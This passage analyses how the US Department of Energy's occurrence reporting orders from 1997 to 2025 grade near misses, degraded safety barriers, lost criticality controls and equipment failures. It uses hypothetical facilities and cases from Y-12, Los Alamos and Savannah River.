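The Department of Energy's current order takes potential harm into account for contact with energy but not for falling steel, and the boundary between them is unclear. Its definition of hazardous energy includes stored mechanical energy, so a site could argue that a falling pipe that brushes a worker's sleeve meets criterion 2D(1). On that reading, the event is graded High if the pipe touches him and Informational if it misses by an inch. The department's separate 2025 order for the Office of Nuclear Energy kept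 the criterion for contact with hazardous energy and dropped Group 10.

The 2017 order gives no reason for the fixed low level, but there are two reasonable arguments for it. First, it makes grading faster. Staff have two hours to categorize an occurrence, and deciding whether an event was a near miss is much quicker than estimating how many people it might have killed. Second, it makes grades more consistent. Before 2017, staff graded each near miss by its potential risk, so two sites could grade the same kind of event, such as a falling pipe, differently. DOE's 2019 and 2025 summaries make neither argument.

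A low level may also make sites more willing to report. An Informational report needs no DOE approval and no account of causes, so it takes the contractor less work and is probably less embarrassing. In 2025 DOE urged sites to keep encouraging staff to report concerns and near misses, and to "recognize and celebrate" reporting. It also praised "low-level and voluntary reporting", but it didn't claim that the Informational level persuades people to report. The word "voluntary" is odd because 10(2) is mandatory, and DOE had warned in its 2019 summary that some staff might not know this.

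DOE's own advice supports the main argument against the fixed level. In its 2019 summary, DOE recommends evaluating a near miss as if the bad outcome had occurred, and argues that many serious accidents followed near misses that people had ignored. If the Los Alamos column had killed someone, the report would have been High under 2A(1). DOE gives this advice for learning from near misses, not for setting report levels, but the same reasoning seems to apply to both.

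The low report level also has practical drawbacks, which DOE doesn't discuss in that summary. If the report omits the causes or never reaches ORPS, a crane operator at another site using the same kind of rope, with the same hidden damage, might not learn of the danger. In the Los Alamos case, the organization decided to replace its synthetic hoist ropes every year regardless of how they looked, and DOE published the story, though the report level required neither.

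The arguments for a low level are strongest in the first few hours, when nobody knows much and a quick notice matters more than an accurate grade, and weaker two months later, when the site knows why the rope broke and who was standing nearby. DOE could keep the quick Informational notice and still require a full account of causes for any near miss that could have killed someone.

### When a near miss becomes an enforcement matter

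A near miss can also be evidence that a contractor broke a safety rule. Under the Department of Energy (DOE) worker safety rule, contractors that the government indemnifies against nuclear liability can face civil penalties for violations, as can their subcontractors and suppliers. DOE's Office of Enforcement handles these cases. Contractors report possible violations to that office through the Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS), which is separate from ORPS.

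The two systems have been linked since at least the 1990s. In the Department of Energy's *Operational Procedures* (1998), the enforcement office based its reporting thresholds for nuclear safety violations on the occurrence reporting order of the time. The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Noncompliance Reporting Criteria*, which took effect alongside the 2017 order, lists the ORPS criteria that contractors should check for possible violations of worker safety rules. A companion list covers nuclear safety. Both lists include near misses under 10(2), but neither includes 10(1) or 10(3).

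A listed event isn't automatically a violation. The contractor may have a violation to report to NTS if the pipe fell because the crew hadn't secured it as a safety rule required, but may not if the crew followed every rule and a sound bracket broke without warning.

The contractor must make this check even if the program office lets it leave near misses out of ORPS. Contractors must keep screening Informational events and treat them as potentially reportable to NTS, according to a footnote to the lists. The enforcement office could therefore receive a report on a near miss that other sites never learn about.

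The Informational level doesn't limit the enforcement office either. According to EFCOG (2018), an association of DOE contractors, the office decides whether to investigate based on how significant a violation is for safety or security. The office can therefore treat a near miss that could have killed someone as more serious than one that could have broken an arm, which the ORPS levels don't allow.

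This gives contractors a reason to be careful about what they call a near miss. If a manager reports the falling pipe as a management concern instead, the ORPS level stays the same but the event is no longer on either enforcement list. The chance test allows this as long as the manager concludes that a warning sign or a strip of tape was the main reason nobody got hurt. The label doesn't change whether there was a violation, and DOE can still investigate one, but the event's category no longer prompts anyone to look for it.

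Contractors also have reasons to be candid. A Facility Representative who follows the work closely may learn about the pipe anyway, and a contractor that played it down would then look worse. According to the Department of Energy's *Enforcement Process Overview* (2021), the rules give officials "wide latitude and discretion" in investigating violations and in weighing mitigating and aggravating factors, so an early and honest report might count in the contractor's favor. The same discretion makes it hard for a contractor to know beforehand how much a report will help. As early as 1995, a Department of Energy handbook on its enforcement program put contractors' own efforts to find and fix problems ahead of "a heavy enforcement hand".

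Keeping 10(1) off the lists may encourage candor, since managers can raise a worry without automatically starting a legal review. But it also means that two labels for very similar events carry different legal risks, and the person choosing between them usually works for the company that would pay the penalty. If a site's near misses fall while its management concerns rise, the work may have become safer, or managers may be labeling similar events differently.

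## How degraded barriers and other latent conditions are graded

A weakness found before anything goes wrong can be graded Informational, Low or High, whereas a near miss is always Informational. The Department of Energy's 2017 order divides these weaknesses among several groups, and the table lists the main criteria.

| Criterion | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 3A(1) | Breach of a technical safety requirement | High |
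| 3C(2) | No documented control left against an accidental chain reaction | High |
| 3C(3) | One further loss could make a chain reaction possible | High |
| 7(2) | Substantially increased danger from a nuclear explosive | High |
| 2D(2) | Uncontrolled hazardous energy, such as a live wire | Low |
| 3A(2) | Breach of another credited control | Low |
| 3B(2) | Existing gap in the safety analysis | Low |
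| 3C(4) | Deficient analysis or degraded controls for chain reactions | Low |
| 4A(1) | Safety equipment unable to do its job when needed | Low |
| 4C(1) | Counterfeit part in safety equipment | Low |
| 7(3) | Lesser harm to nuclear explosive safety | Low |
| 3A(3) | Late test of equipment that still worked | Informational |
| 4A(2) | Safety-class equipment unable to do its job when not needed | Informational |
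| 4C(2) | Counterfeit part elsewhere that could endanger people | Informational |
| 4C(3) | Defective part that could endanger people | Informational |

None of these criteria requires an injury or a release, and eleven of the fifteen rank above a near miss. Some cover acts as well as conditions. When a crew breaks a safety requirement, for example, that is an act, but the site has to report it because a protection was missing at the time.

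### Rules, equipment and analysis

The hypothetical drum building, with its fans and filters, shows how the levels in Groups 3 and 4 fit together.

| What happens | Criterion | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A crew opens a drum while the fans are off | 3A(1) | High |
| Technicians test the filters two months late, and they fail | 3A(1) and 4A(1) | High |
| Technicians test the filters on time, and they fail | 4A(1) | Low |
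| Workers use drums without the vented lids that the analysis relies on, though no technical safety requirement mentions lids | 3A(2) | Low |
| An engineer finds that the analysis assumed smaller drums than the ones in use | 3B(2) | Low |
| Technicians test the filters two months late, and they pass | 3A(3) | Informational |
| The fans break down while the building is closed and nobody needs them | 4A(2) | Informational |

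A late test breaches a technical safety requirement, which would normally be graded High. The order makes an exception if the late test is the only problem and the equipment turns out to work, so the level depends on a result that nobody knew when the deadline passed. Grading by the result is reasonable for telling DOE how well protected the building was, but it makes less sense for learning why technicians missed the date, because the scheduling mistake is the same whether the equipment passes or fails.

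Broken equipment is graded lower than a violation of the technical safety requirements. If filters fail a test done on schedule, the occurrence is Low as long as the operator then follows the requirements, even though the filters may have been useless for most of a year. If a crew violates the requirements by opening one drum for five minutes with the fans off, the occurrence is High. The lower-graded occurrence can be the more dangerous one. But equipment wears out even in well-run buildings, while a violation suggests that the people or procedures meant to deal with worn-out equipment have failed too.

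Criterion 3A(1) also covers specific administrative controls, which the Department of Energy (2022) describes as administrative controls that prevent or mitigate a hazard or accident scenario. A limit on the total plutonium in the building could be such a control. Exceeding that limit would have the same report level as opening a drum without the fans.

Criterion 3A(2) exempts events that consist only of a violation of a safety management program, such as training or quality assurance. Without this exemption, every lapsed training certificate could be reportable at a site whose safety analysis cites its training program. But poor training is a typical latent condition in Reason's sense, and the exemption often leaves it to a manager's judgment under criterion 10(1).

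A gap in the analysis becomes reportable under 3B(2) when staff formally determine that they have an unreviewed safety question and the determination reveals an inadequacy that already exists. A positive determination about next year's plan to accept larger drums wouldn't count, but it would if the larger drums were already in the building. As the criterion is worded, an engineer's suspicion isn't enough, so some time may pass between the first doubt and the report. If the larger drums also took the building's radioactive inventory above what its hazard category allows, 3B(1) would make the occurrence High.

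A technical safety requirement may let a building run for a set time with safety equipment out of service if staff take certain steps. In its 2013 answers on the earlier order, the Department of Energy ruled that the equipment failure was reportable even if staff took every step on time. It wanted data on how widely safety equipment was failing across its sites. The 2017 order contains a note to the same effect. Criterion 4A(1) also covers the support systems that safety equipment needs, which might include the power supply to the fans.

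If equipment breaks when nobody needs it, the site has to report the failure under 4A only if the equipment is safety-class. The air monitor in the sorting room is safety-significant, so if it breaks while the building is closed, the site does not have to report it under 4A.

### Faults that don't count as degradation

Subgroup 4A applies only to what the Department of Energy calls "performance degradation", which has three exclusions:

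- a burned-out power light on a radiation monitor that still detects radiation and sounds its alarm;
- equipment that is out of calibration on the safe side, such as a low-level alarm that goes off too early;
- the temporary loss of a component while a redundant one is running or ready to run, if the facility stays within the safety basis that DOE approved.

The light and the early alarm leave people as well protected as before. The exclusion for redundant components, however, leaves out something an engineer might want to know. Suppose the drum building has two fans, either of which can draw enough air through the filters. If one burns out and the other keeps running, the site has nothing to report under 4A, although the building has lost its spare. If the second fan then fails when the building needs it, the occurrence is Low.

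The order gives no reason for this exclusion, but designers install spares because they expect some components to fail, and reporting every failed fan or pump would make more important reports harder to notice. The order also doesn't define "temporary", so one site might stop relying on the exclusion after a day and another after a month.

The spare fan may have the same fault, which is a bigger problem. If the first fan failed because technicians used the wrong grease, the second probably has it too, and the building is less safe than it looks. A careful manager could report this under 10(1) but isn't required to.

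### Bad parts and live circuits

A counterfeit part is one that was copied or substituted without the right to do so, or whose material or performance was misrepresented. A suspect part is one that may not meet accepted specifications. DOE grades either kind as Low if staff find it in safety-class or safety-significant equipment, even if the equipment works. It grades a part that is only defective as Informational, wherever staff find it. A counterfeit bolt in a safety-class fan therefore gets a higher grade than a genuine bolt made of weak steel, even if the counterfeit is stronger.

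The order doesn't explain this, but a fake suggests that the supplier's paperwork is unreliable, and other sites may have bought from the same supplier. Whatever the report level, reports on both kinds of part must identify the maker or supplier, the part number, the quantity and how staff found the problem. Near-miss reports have no comparable requirement.

Criterion 2D(2) covers discovering an uncontrolled energy source and failing to follow the site's process for isolating hazardous energy, if the failure could have exposed a worker. In its 2013 answers, the Department of Energy treated a circuit as live if only an automatic control was keeping it off, presumably because the control could switch it back on. A lock on the wrong switch could be reportable, but a typing error in the paperwork that didn't affect the isolation wasn't. These answers interpreted the earlier order, but their reasoning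 also fits the current criterion.

The order exempts some weaknesses that a planned check catches in time. A site needn't report a counterfeit bolt that inspectors find on delivery, or a live wire that an electrician finds during a zero-energy check (the test for power before work starts). Group 7 similarly exempts faulty tools that staff find before the tools enter a nuclear explosive area. These exemptions mean that a site doesn't build up a long record of occurrences just because it looks hard for faults. But ORPS may have no record of how often electricians find power where the drawings show none, which would be a useful sign that the drawings are wrong.

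### Counting the controls against a chain reaction

Some uranium and plutonium atoms split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If there is enough material close enough together, the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. Reactors are designed to sustain this reaction, but an accidental one on a workbench can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation.

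The Department of Energy's order grades criticality problems mainly by what still stands between the facility and an accident:

| Criterion | Situation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 3C(1) | A criticality accident happens | High |
| 3C(2) | No documented control is available to prevent one, and only undocumented barriers have done so | High |
| 3C(3) | The site has lost one or more documented controls, and the loss of one more could make an accident possible | High |
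| 3C(4) | The analysis is deficient or a control has degraded, so that adequate controls weren't in place for a credible accident | Low |

This scale fits the double-contingency principle, a design rule that a process should be set up so that a criticality accident would take at least two unlikely, independent changes at the same time. Owen and Kupferer (2008), in *Activity Report for Week Ending November 21, 2008*, cite a DOE standard for this definition. They were site representatives of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at DOE's defense nuclear sites. If a process follows the principle, no single failure can cause an accident, but a second might. Criterion 3C(3) covers the time between the two failures.

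Suppose workers store uranium metal in cans in one room. The criticality analysis sets a mass limit of 5 kilograms per can, so that no can holds enough for a chain reaction, and a minimum spacing of 50 centimeters, so that few neutrons pass between cans. These numbers are illustrative. The analysts have shown that the room stays safe if one can holds twice its mass limit, or if two properly filled cans touch, but not if both happen together.

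| State of the room | Documented controls left | Criterion and level |
|---|---|---|
| All cans are within both limits | Mass and spacing | None |
| A worker puts 9 kilograms in one can, but the cans are far enough apart | Spacing | 3C(3), High |
| All cans are within the mass limit, but someone pushes two together | Mass | 3C(3), High |
| The 9-kilogram can is too close to another, and only a leftover sheet of neutron-absorbing plastic prevents a chain reaction | None | 3C(2), High |
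| A chain reaction starts | None | 3C(1), High |

The two failures have to be independent. If a worker who is short of shelf space tends to overfill the cans and also push them together, a single cause can remove both controls, so they don't count as two.

All but the first state are High, so an analyst can't tell an overfilled can from an accident by the level alone. The two have different criterion codes, so an analyst who wants to know how close a site has come to an accident should count the codes.

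### Why an overfilled can outranks a falling column

The worker who overfills a can causes a High occurrence, even though the overfilling has no effect that anyone could see or feel and one control still works. The near miss with the steel column at Los Alamos is only Informational on its own, although no barrier prevented an injury. If DOE graded falling steel as it grades criticality, the near miss would be closest to criterion 3C(2) and would be graded High.

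The difference may exist because criticality is harder to notice. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board point out that most workers find it less intuitive than hazards like heat or electricity. Sites also have written lists of criticality controls, so they can count what is left after a failure. It's much harder to count what kept a pipe from hitting someone. The number of people at risk doesn't explain the difference. According to the Board's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025), most criticality accidents wouldn't exceed the consequence thresholds for the public or for other workers on the site. The danger is mainly to the people nearby, as it is with a falling column.

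The same idea appears in civilian regulation. In *NRC Bulletin 91-01* (1991), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked uranium fuel companies how they made sure that staff promptly evaluated and reported degraded criticality controls.

DOE sites also use their own scales for criticality infractions, the local term for breaches of these controls. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017), a trade publication, sites generally use Level 3 when one barrier is left and Levels 4 and 5 for the least severe infractions. In 2001 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board listed consistent infraction reporting among the improvements DOE needed. The Department of Energy's *2024 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) still counts infractions by each site's own criteria. An infraction graded at a site may not reach ORPS, the central database. The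 same report mentions one at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, that the laboratory should have reported there but didn't.

### Where the count goes wrong

The Low level for deficient analysis is hard to defend, because most of the controls that a site can count come from that analysis. According to an American standard quoted by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff, the few criticality accidents in industrial operations resulted from a failure to anticipate conditions, and none from a faulty calculation. If analysts overlook a scenario, the site may have no control for it, and therefore no loss of control to report.

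A gap in the analysis on its own gets the lowest report level in the subgroup, even though such gaps have led to accidents. There is some justification for this, since many gaps probably turn out to be harmless once analysts do the missing work. If a gap means that no documented control could prevent an accident, 3C(2) also applies and the report level is High.

Another difficulty is that 3C(3) requires a loss. In 2008 Owen and Kupferer described work at Y-12, a uranium processing site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that didn't comply with the double-contingency principle. Some processes relied on geometry alone, such as a vessel whose shape lets enough neutrons escape to prevent a chain reaction. The contractor asked DOE's local office to let it continue the work while it revised its plan for applying the standard. A metal vessel doesn't easily change shape, so these processes may have been quite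 safe. But when a process has only one control, losing it could lead to an accident. Read literally, 3C(3) doesn't apply to such a process, because the site hasn't lost a control.

The count also depends on what analysts call "unlikely". The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that analysts at Y-12 had misapplied the principle and treated some failures as unlikely when they didn't meet the definition. The site then reviewed 137 criticality evaluations for similar problems. If one of the two controls listed in an evaluation is much weaker than it looks, a site that loses the stronger one is in more danger than the criterion suggests.

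### Nuclear explosives

Group 7 of the Department of Energy's order also gives high levels to weakened safety without damage, though it doesn't count controls. Damage to a nuclear explosive is High under 7(1) if it credibly threatens nuclear explosive safety. Under 7(2), an event is also High if it substantially increased the potential for such consequences, even if the device is intact. The order's examples are:

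- unauthorized electrical, mechanical or other energy entering the explosive;
- an unauthorized compromise of a safety feature installed on it;
- a mix-up between a real explosive and a look-alike assembly;
- a violation of a nuclear explosive safety rule.

If technicians bring a real device into a room where they expect a look-alike, they might treat it as harmless, which is dangerous even if the device is in perfect condition.

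Criterion 7(3), graded Low, covers events with an "adverse effect" on nuclear explosive safety, such as work by uncertified staff, use of unauthorized tools, or a breach of the rule that two people must be present. It also covers the discovery of a badly designed tool that could let energy into the explosive. Telling an adverse effect from a substantial increase in danger takes judgment, but many cases are clear from the examples.

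### Real cases

In mid-2025, molten uranium at Y-12 failed to flow from its crucible into the molds, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending July 4, 2025* (2025). This left a single 24-kilogram piece, which operators took to a press to break up for storage. The criticality evaluation required them to remove metal after each break until less than 20 kilograms remained, but they broke up the entire piece before removing any metal.

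The operators had followed their instructions. The procedure for abnormal castings told them to break the metal according to the posted requirements, but the 20-kilogram rule was in the operating procedure for the press, not on the sign. The mistake in the procedure was a latent condition that did no harm until a failed casting put an unusually heavy piece in the press.

The inspectors did not record how old the mistake was or give an ORPS level. Under the 2017 order, the level would depend on which other documented controls applied to the press. If losing one more control could have made an accident possible, the occurrence would be High under 3C(3). If several controls remained, it might have been Low or not reportable under 3C. The contractor decided to correct the procedure and, after questions from an inspector, to tell other facilities about the problem.

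Another Y-12 case gives a better idea of how long such a weakness can last. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported in November 2019 that a criticality evaluation depended on keeping sand from failed production runs out of a piece of equipment called a sand separator. After staff found a uranium buildup there, engineers wrote specific actions into the evaluation. About seven months later, a revision replaced these with a more general limit and left the details to the operating procedure. The next revision of that procedure omitted them. The Board's references to the original discovery are from 2017, so the gap may have lasted more than a year. The contractor's engineers noticed it while answering a question from a Facility Representative.

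In August 2011, staff in the plutonium building at Los Alamos exceeded the posted criticality limit by moving items together to photograph them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) classifies this as a management concern in Significance Category 3, toward the lower end of the scale then in use. The report's title suggests wider problems with process and communication.

Savannah River, a DOE nuclear site in South Carolina, had graded a comparable problem one category higher in January 2007. Engineers there found that staff had applied the wrong mass limit to several processing cells and had therefore scheduled flushes too far apart. One missed flush violated the double-contingency analysis.

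Both cases came under a 2003 manual that the Department of Energy replaced at the end of August 2011. Under the 2017 order, Los Alamos could call the photographs a management concern only if they met no other criterion. Staff would first have to count the controls that remained after they exceeded the limit. If one remained, the report would be High rather than Informational.

### The need for a written list

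All of these judgments depend on a written, approved list of controls. For the fans and filters, that list is the documented safety analysis. The Department of Energy's nuclear safety rules require this analysis to cover all hazards, not only radiological ones.

Criticality controls have a partly separate list. The contractor records the controls for each activity in a criticality evaluation, under a safety program that DOE's local office approves. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's 2025 review, many are administrative limits or fixed features of the equipment, and the standard for safety analyses doesn't explicitly include these among the criticality controls to consider for safety-class or safety-significant status. This may be why 3C refers to "documented" controls, while 3A(2) refers to credited ones.

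Even an approved list depends on judgment. The criticality standard doesn't define a "credible" accident, so the engineers and supervisors involved decide which accidents are credible. The list must also reach the people who do the work, which didn't happen in either Y-12 case. The Board's staff found that sites had become worse at putting controls into practice because they had difficulty keeping experienced contractor staff.

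A laboratory or AI company without a list of its controls can't easily count how many are left, so the report level would depend mostly on how worried someone was.

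## How the categories changed from the 1990s to 2025

Since 2017, DOE's rules have assigned every near miss the lowest report level. Twenty years earlier, DOE graded near misses by how many barriers were left, much as it now grades lost criticality controls. By 2011, it was asking managers to grade each near miss by its risk.

In January 1993 the Department of Energy replaced its May 1990 order with a new one. New versions followed in 1995, 1997, 2003, 2011 and 2017. In August 2025 a separate and much shorter order replaced the 2017 version at facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy.

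| Version | Grades | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 manual | Emergency, Unusual, Off-Normal | 129 |
| 2003 manual | Operational Emergency, 1 to 4, R (recurring) | 69 |
| 2011 order | Operational Emergency, 1 to 4, R (recurring) | 91 |
| 2017 order | High, Low, Informational | 70 |
| 2025 Office of Nuclear Energy order | None | 27 |

The figures for 1997 and 2003 come from Lawrence Livermore, and the figure for 2017 is DOE's own, from January 2026. The other two are counts of the numbered criteria in each order. They are only a rough guide to how much a site had to report, since one broad criterion can cover more events than several narrow ones. The 2011 order, for example, had three criteria for electrical energy and three nearly identical ones for other hazardous energy, and DOE merged the two sets in 2017.

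The next table follows near misses, management concerns, criticality controls and safety equipment through four of the versions.

| | 1997 | 2011 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Unusual or Off-Normal | 1 to 3 | Informational | No criterion |
| Management concern | Unusual or Off-Normal | 1 to 4 | Informational | No criterion |
| No criticality control left | Unusual | 1 | High | No criterion |
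| One criticality control left | Off-Normal | 2 | High | No criterion |
| Safety-class equipment fails when needed | Unusual | 3 | Low | Reportable |
| Safety-significant equipment fails when needed | Off-Normal | 3 | Low | Reportable |

DOE's orders give the purpose of occurrence reporting but seldom the reason a criterion changed, so most of the reasons have to be inferred by comparing the texts.

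### Counting barriers in 1997

The Department of Energy's 1997 manual had three categories: Emergencies, Unusual Occurrences, and Off-Normal Occurrences. A separate order on emergency management defined Emergencies. For an Unusual Occurrence, the facility manager had to notify the headquarters emergency operations center within two hours of categorizing it. Off-Normal Occurrences did not require this notification.

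A near miss took its grade from two things: the occurrence it had nearly become, and the number of barriers still working.

| Barriers left | It nearly became an Unusual Occurrence | It nearly became an Off-Normal Occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unusual | Off-Normal |
| One, after others had failed | Off-Normal | Off-Normal |
| Two or more | Not a near miss | Not a near miss |

Suppose three independent safeguards keep water away from the safety-class filters in the hypothetical drum building: a drain, a metal shield and a shutoff valve. If the filters fail when the building needs them, that is an Unusual Occurrence. If all three safeguards fail during a leak but the filters happen to stay dry, the near miss is also Unusual. If two fail, it is Off-Normal. If only the drain blocks, there is no near miss to report.

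Criticality events were graded the same way. The loss of every valid control was Unusual, and a violation that left only one was Off-Normal. The current order oddly grades an overfilled can of uranium as High and a falling steel column as Informational. In 1997, the can would have been Off-Normal, and the column, with no barrier left, would have been at least Off-Normal, and Unusual if the accident it nearly caused would have been Unusual.

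The 1997 criterion also didn't require a physical event. It was enough that the conditions for an occurrence existed because "all barriers to event initiation were compromised". A latent condition could therefore count as a near miss as soon as someone found it. But the criterion referred to one barrier remaining after others had failed, so it didn't clearly apply to a process that had only one barrier to begin with, if that barrier still worked. The current criterion for lost criticality controls has the same gap.

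The rule was very broad, because a near miss could be to anything else on the list. In 1997 the ten groups included security incidents, financial losses and late projects. A delay of a month or more in starting up a new facility was Off-Normal if it made, or might make, the facility miss its approved performance goals. Read literally, the rule might have required a site that only just avoided such a delay to report a near miss, although it's hard to believe that DOE intended this.

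The manual described management concerns in the same words under both Unusual and Off-Normal, as potential concerns or issues that the facility manager thought worth reporting, and gave no test for choosing between the two categories. Matters likely to worry the press or the public were always Unusual, the same category as a violation of a technical safety requirement, but are now Informational. The older grade suited the notification purpose of ORPS better, because headquarters got a call before the newspapers learned of the matter.

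The 1997 manual also required more of report writers. Staff were supposed to use engineering judgment to find precursors, meaning occurrences that did little harm but could have led to a serious event under different starting conditions. Final reports, including those on Off-Normal Occurrences, had to give a direct cause and identify the root cause.

DOE let sites combine up to 30 similar Off-Normal Occurrences into one "roll-up" report, which suggests that sites had many repetitive events to report. Sites also wrote their own detailed lists of reportable events and were expected to add items to DOE's list. This made the criteria fit each site better but made sites harder to compare. DOE's *Approved Interpretation Guidance for DOE M 232.1-1A*, a running list of official answers about the manual, was an attempt to make reporting consistent across sites, which DOE said it needed to identify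 trends.

Counting barriers makes the consistency problem worse when there is no agreed list of them. One engineer might count a guardrail, a warning sign and a supervisor as three barriers, while another counts only the guardrail. Under the 1997 rule, whether an event was reportable could depend on which count was used.

### Fewer criteria and more grades in 2003

DOE approved a new manual in August 2003. It cut the number of criteria from 129 to 69, according to a staff notice in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's procedures for carrying out the manual (LLNL, 2003). The number of categories rose from three to six, and security incidents and dollar losses were no longer reportable as occurrences.

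Livermore described the four numbered categories as significant, moderate, minor and "some" impact. The other two categories were Operational Emergencies and Category R, for recurring problems. Because Category R didn't indicate how serious a problem was, the 2003 manual had five levels of seriousness.

Sites were still meant to study the small events that fell off the list when it was cut nearly in half, though DOE headquarters would hear less about them. LLNL defined a "non-reportable event" as one that belonged to a reporting group but stayed below every threshold, and that the laboratory had chosen to include in its required performance analysis. This division of labor seems sensible as long as the site really does the analysis, but an engineer elsewhere in DOE can't learn from that analysis.

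The extra grades let the laboratory put more effort into more serious occurrences. For emergencies, recurring problems and Categories 1 and 2, a trained investigator had to take part. For Category 3, someone who had passed two courses could determine the apparent cause. The procedures set no such qualification for Category 4.

DOE's enforcement office had based its own thresholds for nuclear safety violations on the ORPS occurrence categories, so changing the categories could change what a contractor had to report as a possible violation. The office addressed this in *Enforcement Guidance Supplement EGS 03-02*, which called the 2003 criteria "significantly revised". Anyone who uses another body's severity scale for legal purposes has the same problem.

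Livermore's procedures also show that reporting can depend heavily on who counts as the facility manager. The laboratory treated its whole operation, including a separate test site, as a single facility, with the laboratory director as facility manager. The director's duties then passed to associate directors and duty officers. At another site, the facility manager might run one building. A concern that seems serious to the manager of one building can seem minor to the director of a whole laboratory, so the same criterion for management concerns could produce different reports at the two sites.

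Even the start of the two-hour limit for categorizing an occurrence was uncertain. In Livermore's notice to staff, the limit ran from discovery, but in an attachment to the same procedures it ran from "identification as a reportable occurrence", which could be much later. DOE's current definition of discovery rules out the later starting point, though the examples in its training module are still closer to it.

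### Grading by judgment in 2011

The Department of Energy's 2011 order kept the six categories, which DOE described as a way to reflect "perceived risk". Sites had until January 2012 to start using the order, so that DOE could change its software and contracting officers could change the contracts.

The near-miss criterion, 10(3), now had two parts joined by "or". An event was a near miss to a reportable occurrence if "something physically happened that was unexpected or unintended", or if "no or only one barrier prevented an event from having a reportable consequence". Only the second part kept the 1997 limit of at most one remaining barrier. Taken literally, the first part meant that an unexpected event could be a near miss no matter how many barriers remained, although sites probably read the two parts together in most cases.

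| Version | Barriers that could remain in a near miss |
|---|---|
| 1997 | None or one |
| 2011 | None or one, or any number if something unexpected physically happened |
| 2017 | None |

The bigger change from 1997 was in how near misses were graded. Barriers were now a factor only in whether an event counted as a near miss. To choose among Categories 1, 2 and 3, the manager had to evaluate the potential risks and the extent to which people had been exposed to the hazard. Management concerns could fall in any category from 1 to 4, and the grade was supposed to reflect potential risks and the effect on safe operations.

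Had the 2011 order still applied when a 7,000-pound column fell at Los Alamos in 2018, the manager would have considered what the column could have done and how many people were within its reach. The manager could easily have defended Category 1 or 2 if a crew had just walked out from under it, but Category 3 might have been enough if the only person nearby was a crane operator in a protected cab. The 2017 order assigns both cases the same level.

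The choice made a practical difference, because each category brought its own duties.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified within two hours | Facility Representative and headquarters | Facility Representative, sometimes headquarters | Facility Representative, sometimes headquarters |
| Analysis of causes | Root cause | Apparent cause | Apparent cause |
| Approval of final report | Facility Representative and program manager | Facility Representative | Facility manager |

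Sites could instead use a locally approved procedure to identify the causes. An apparent cause is the most probable cause of an event that staff can reasonably identify and that local managers have the power to fix. Finding a root cause usually takes more work because staff must also ask what led to the apparent cause.

This gave the contractor a reason to grade near misses low. If its manager chose Category 3, the final report needed only the manager's approval, unless the program or site had decided otherwise, while a Category 2 report went to DOE. The Facility Representative could challenge the grade, but people could honestly disagree about what counted as "potential risk", and a busy official might not pursue every disagreement.

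Contractors questioned the firmer criteria too. A task group of EFCOG, the contractors' association, asked whether sites should report only injuries that happened during planned work, and leave out those that happened while people were walking or getting out of cars. In its 2013 answers on the order, the Department of Energy (DOE) said that the activity made no difference. If contractors and DOE could disagree about what counts as a reportable injury, they could presumably disagree more about how badly a near miss might have ended.

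The 2011 order was stricter than its successor about suspected errors in a safety analysis. A site that declared a potential inadequacy had to report it as Category 3. If further work confirmed the problem, the site moved the report up to Category 2, and if not, down to Category 4. DOE could therefore learn of a suspected error before anyone had confirmed it, provided that the site formally declared it. DOE also received some reports about problems that turned out not to exist.

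### Three levels in 2017

DOE moved to High, Low and Informational levels in 2017. For most criteria, Operational Emergencies and Categories 1 and 2 became High, Category 3 became Low, and Category 4 became Informational. DOE also moved Category 2's description of degraded safety margins into the definition of High, and Category 3's injuries, releases and damaged equipment into the definition of Low.

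Some criteria did not follow the pattern. A confirmed gap in a safety analysis went from Category 2 to Low. A shutdown that senior contractor managers ordered for safety reasons went from Category 4 to High, the same level as one ordered by DOE. Near misses moved the furthest down. In 2011 their lowest possible grade was Category 3, so the pattern would have made them all at least Low, but DOE made them all Informational.

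Managers lost the ability to give a serious near miss a high grade. In addition, even the mildest near miss in 2011 carried duties that now apply only if a near miss also meets a higher criterion.

| | 2011 order, Category 3 | 2017 order, Informational |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notice to DOE | 2 hours after categorization | Close of next business day |
| Written notification | 2 business days | 10 business days |
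| Separate final report | 45 calendar days | None |
| Causes and corrective actions | Required | Optional |
| Entry in ORPS | Required | Program office can let the site keep it |

The 2017 criterion is simpler than either half of the 2011 one, and no manager has to defend a guess about how many people a column might have killed. But DOE could have ended the arguments over grading and still kept the reports in the central database if it had graded every near miss Low. It would still have had to add a requirement to report causes, because Low reports don't have to include them either.

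The Department of Energy's 2017 order has two objectives, notification and learning. The lower level for near misses helps with notification, because officials have fewer urgent messages to read, but it's harder to see how it helps with learning.

### The 2025 order for the Office of Nuclear Energy

In August 2025 the Department of Energy issued NE O 232.2, which replaces the 2017 order for everything under the Office of Nuclear Energy. That includes nuclear facilities and activities that the office authorizes, from design to demolition. The order doesn't cover naval reactors or activities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates.

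The order has seven groups of criteria. DOE dropped Group 7 (nuclear explosives), Group 9 (notices from outside regulators) and Group 10 (management concerns, near misses and public concern), and renumbered transportation as Group 7. Dropping the nuclear explosives group probably matters little for an office concerned with nuclear energy. The order has no report levels, so an occurrence is either reportable or not.

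The department also dropped many criteria within the groups it kept. A fire is now reportable only if it is in a nuclear facility and is either inside the primary confinement or could challenge the safety analysis. A broken leg that needs surgery is reportable only if it meets another criterion, such as five days in hospital. Contact with hazardous energy is still reportable, so the mild shock from the frayed fan cord would still require a report.

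If the drum building and the uranium storage room belonged to the Office of Nuclear Energy, the new order would treat their problems as follows.

| What happens | 2017 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| A crew opens a drum while the fans are off | High | Reportable |
| Technicians test the filters on time, and they fail | Low | Reportable |
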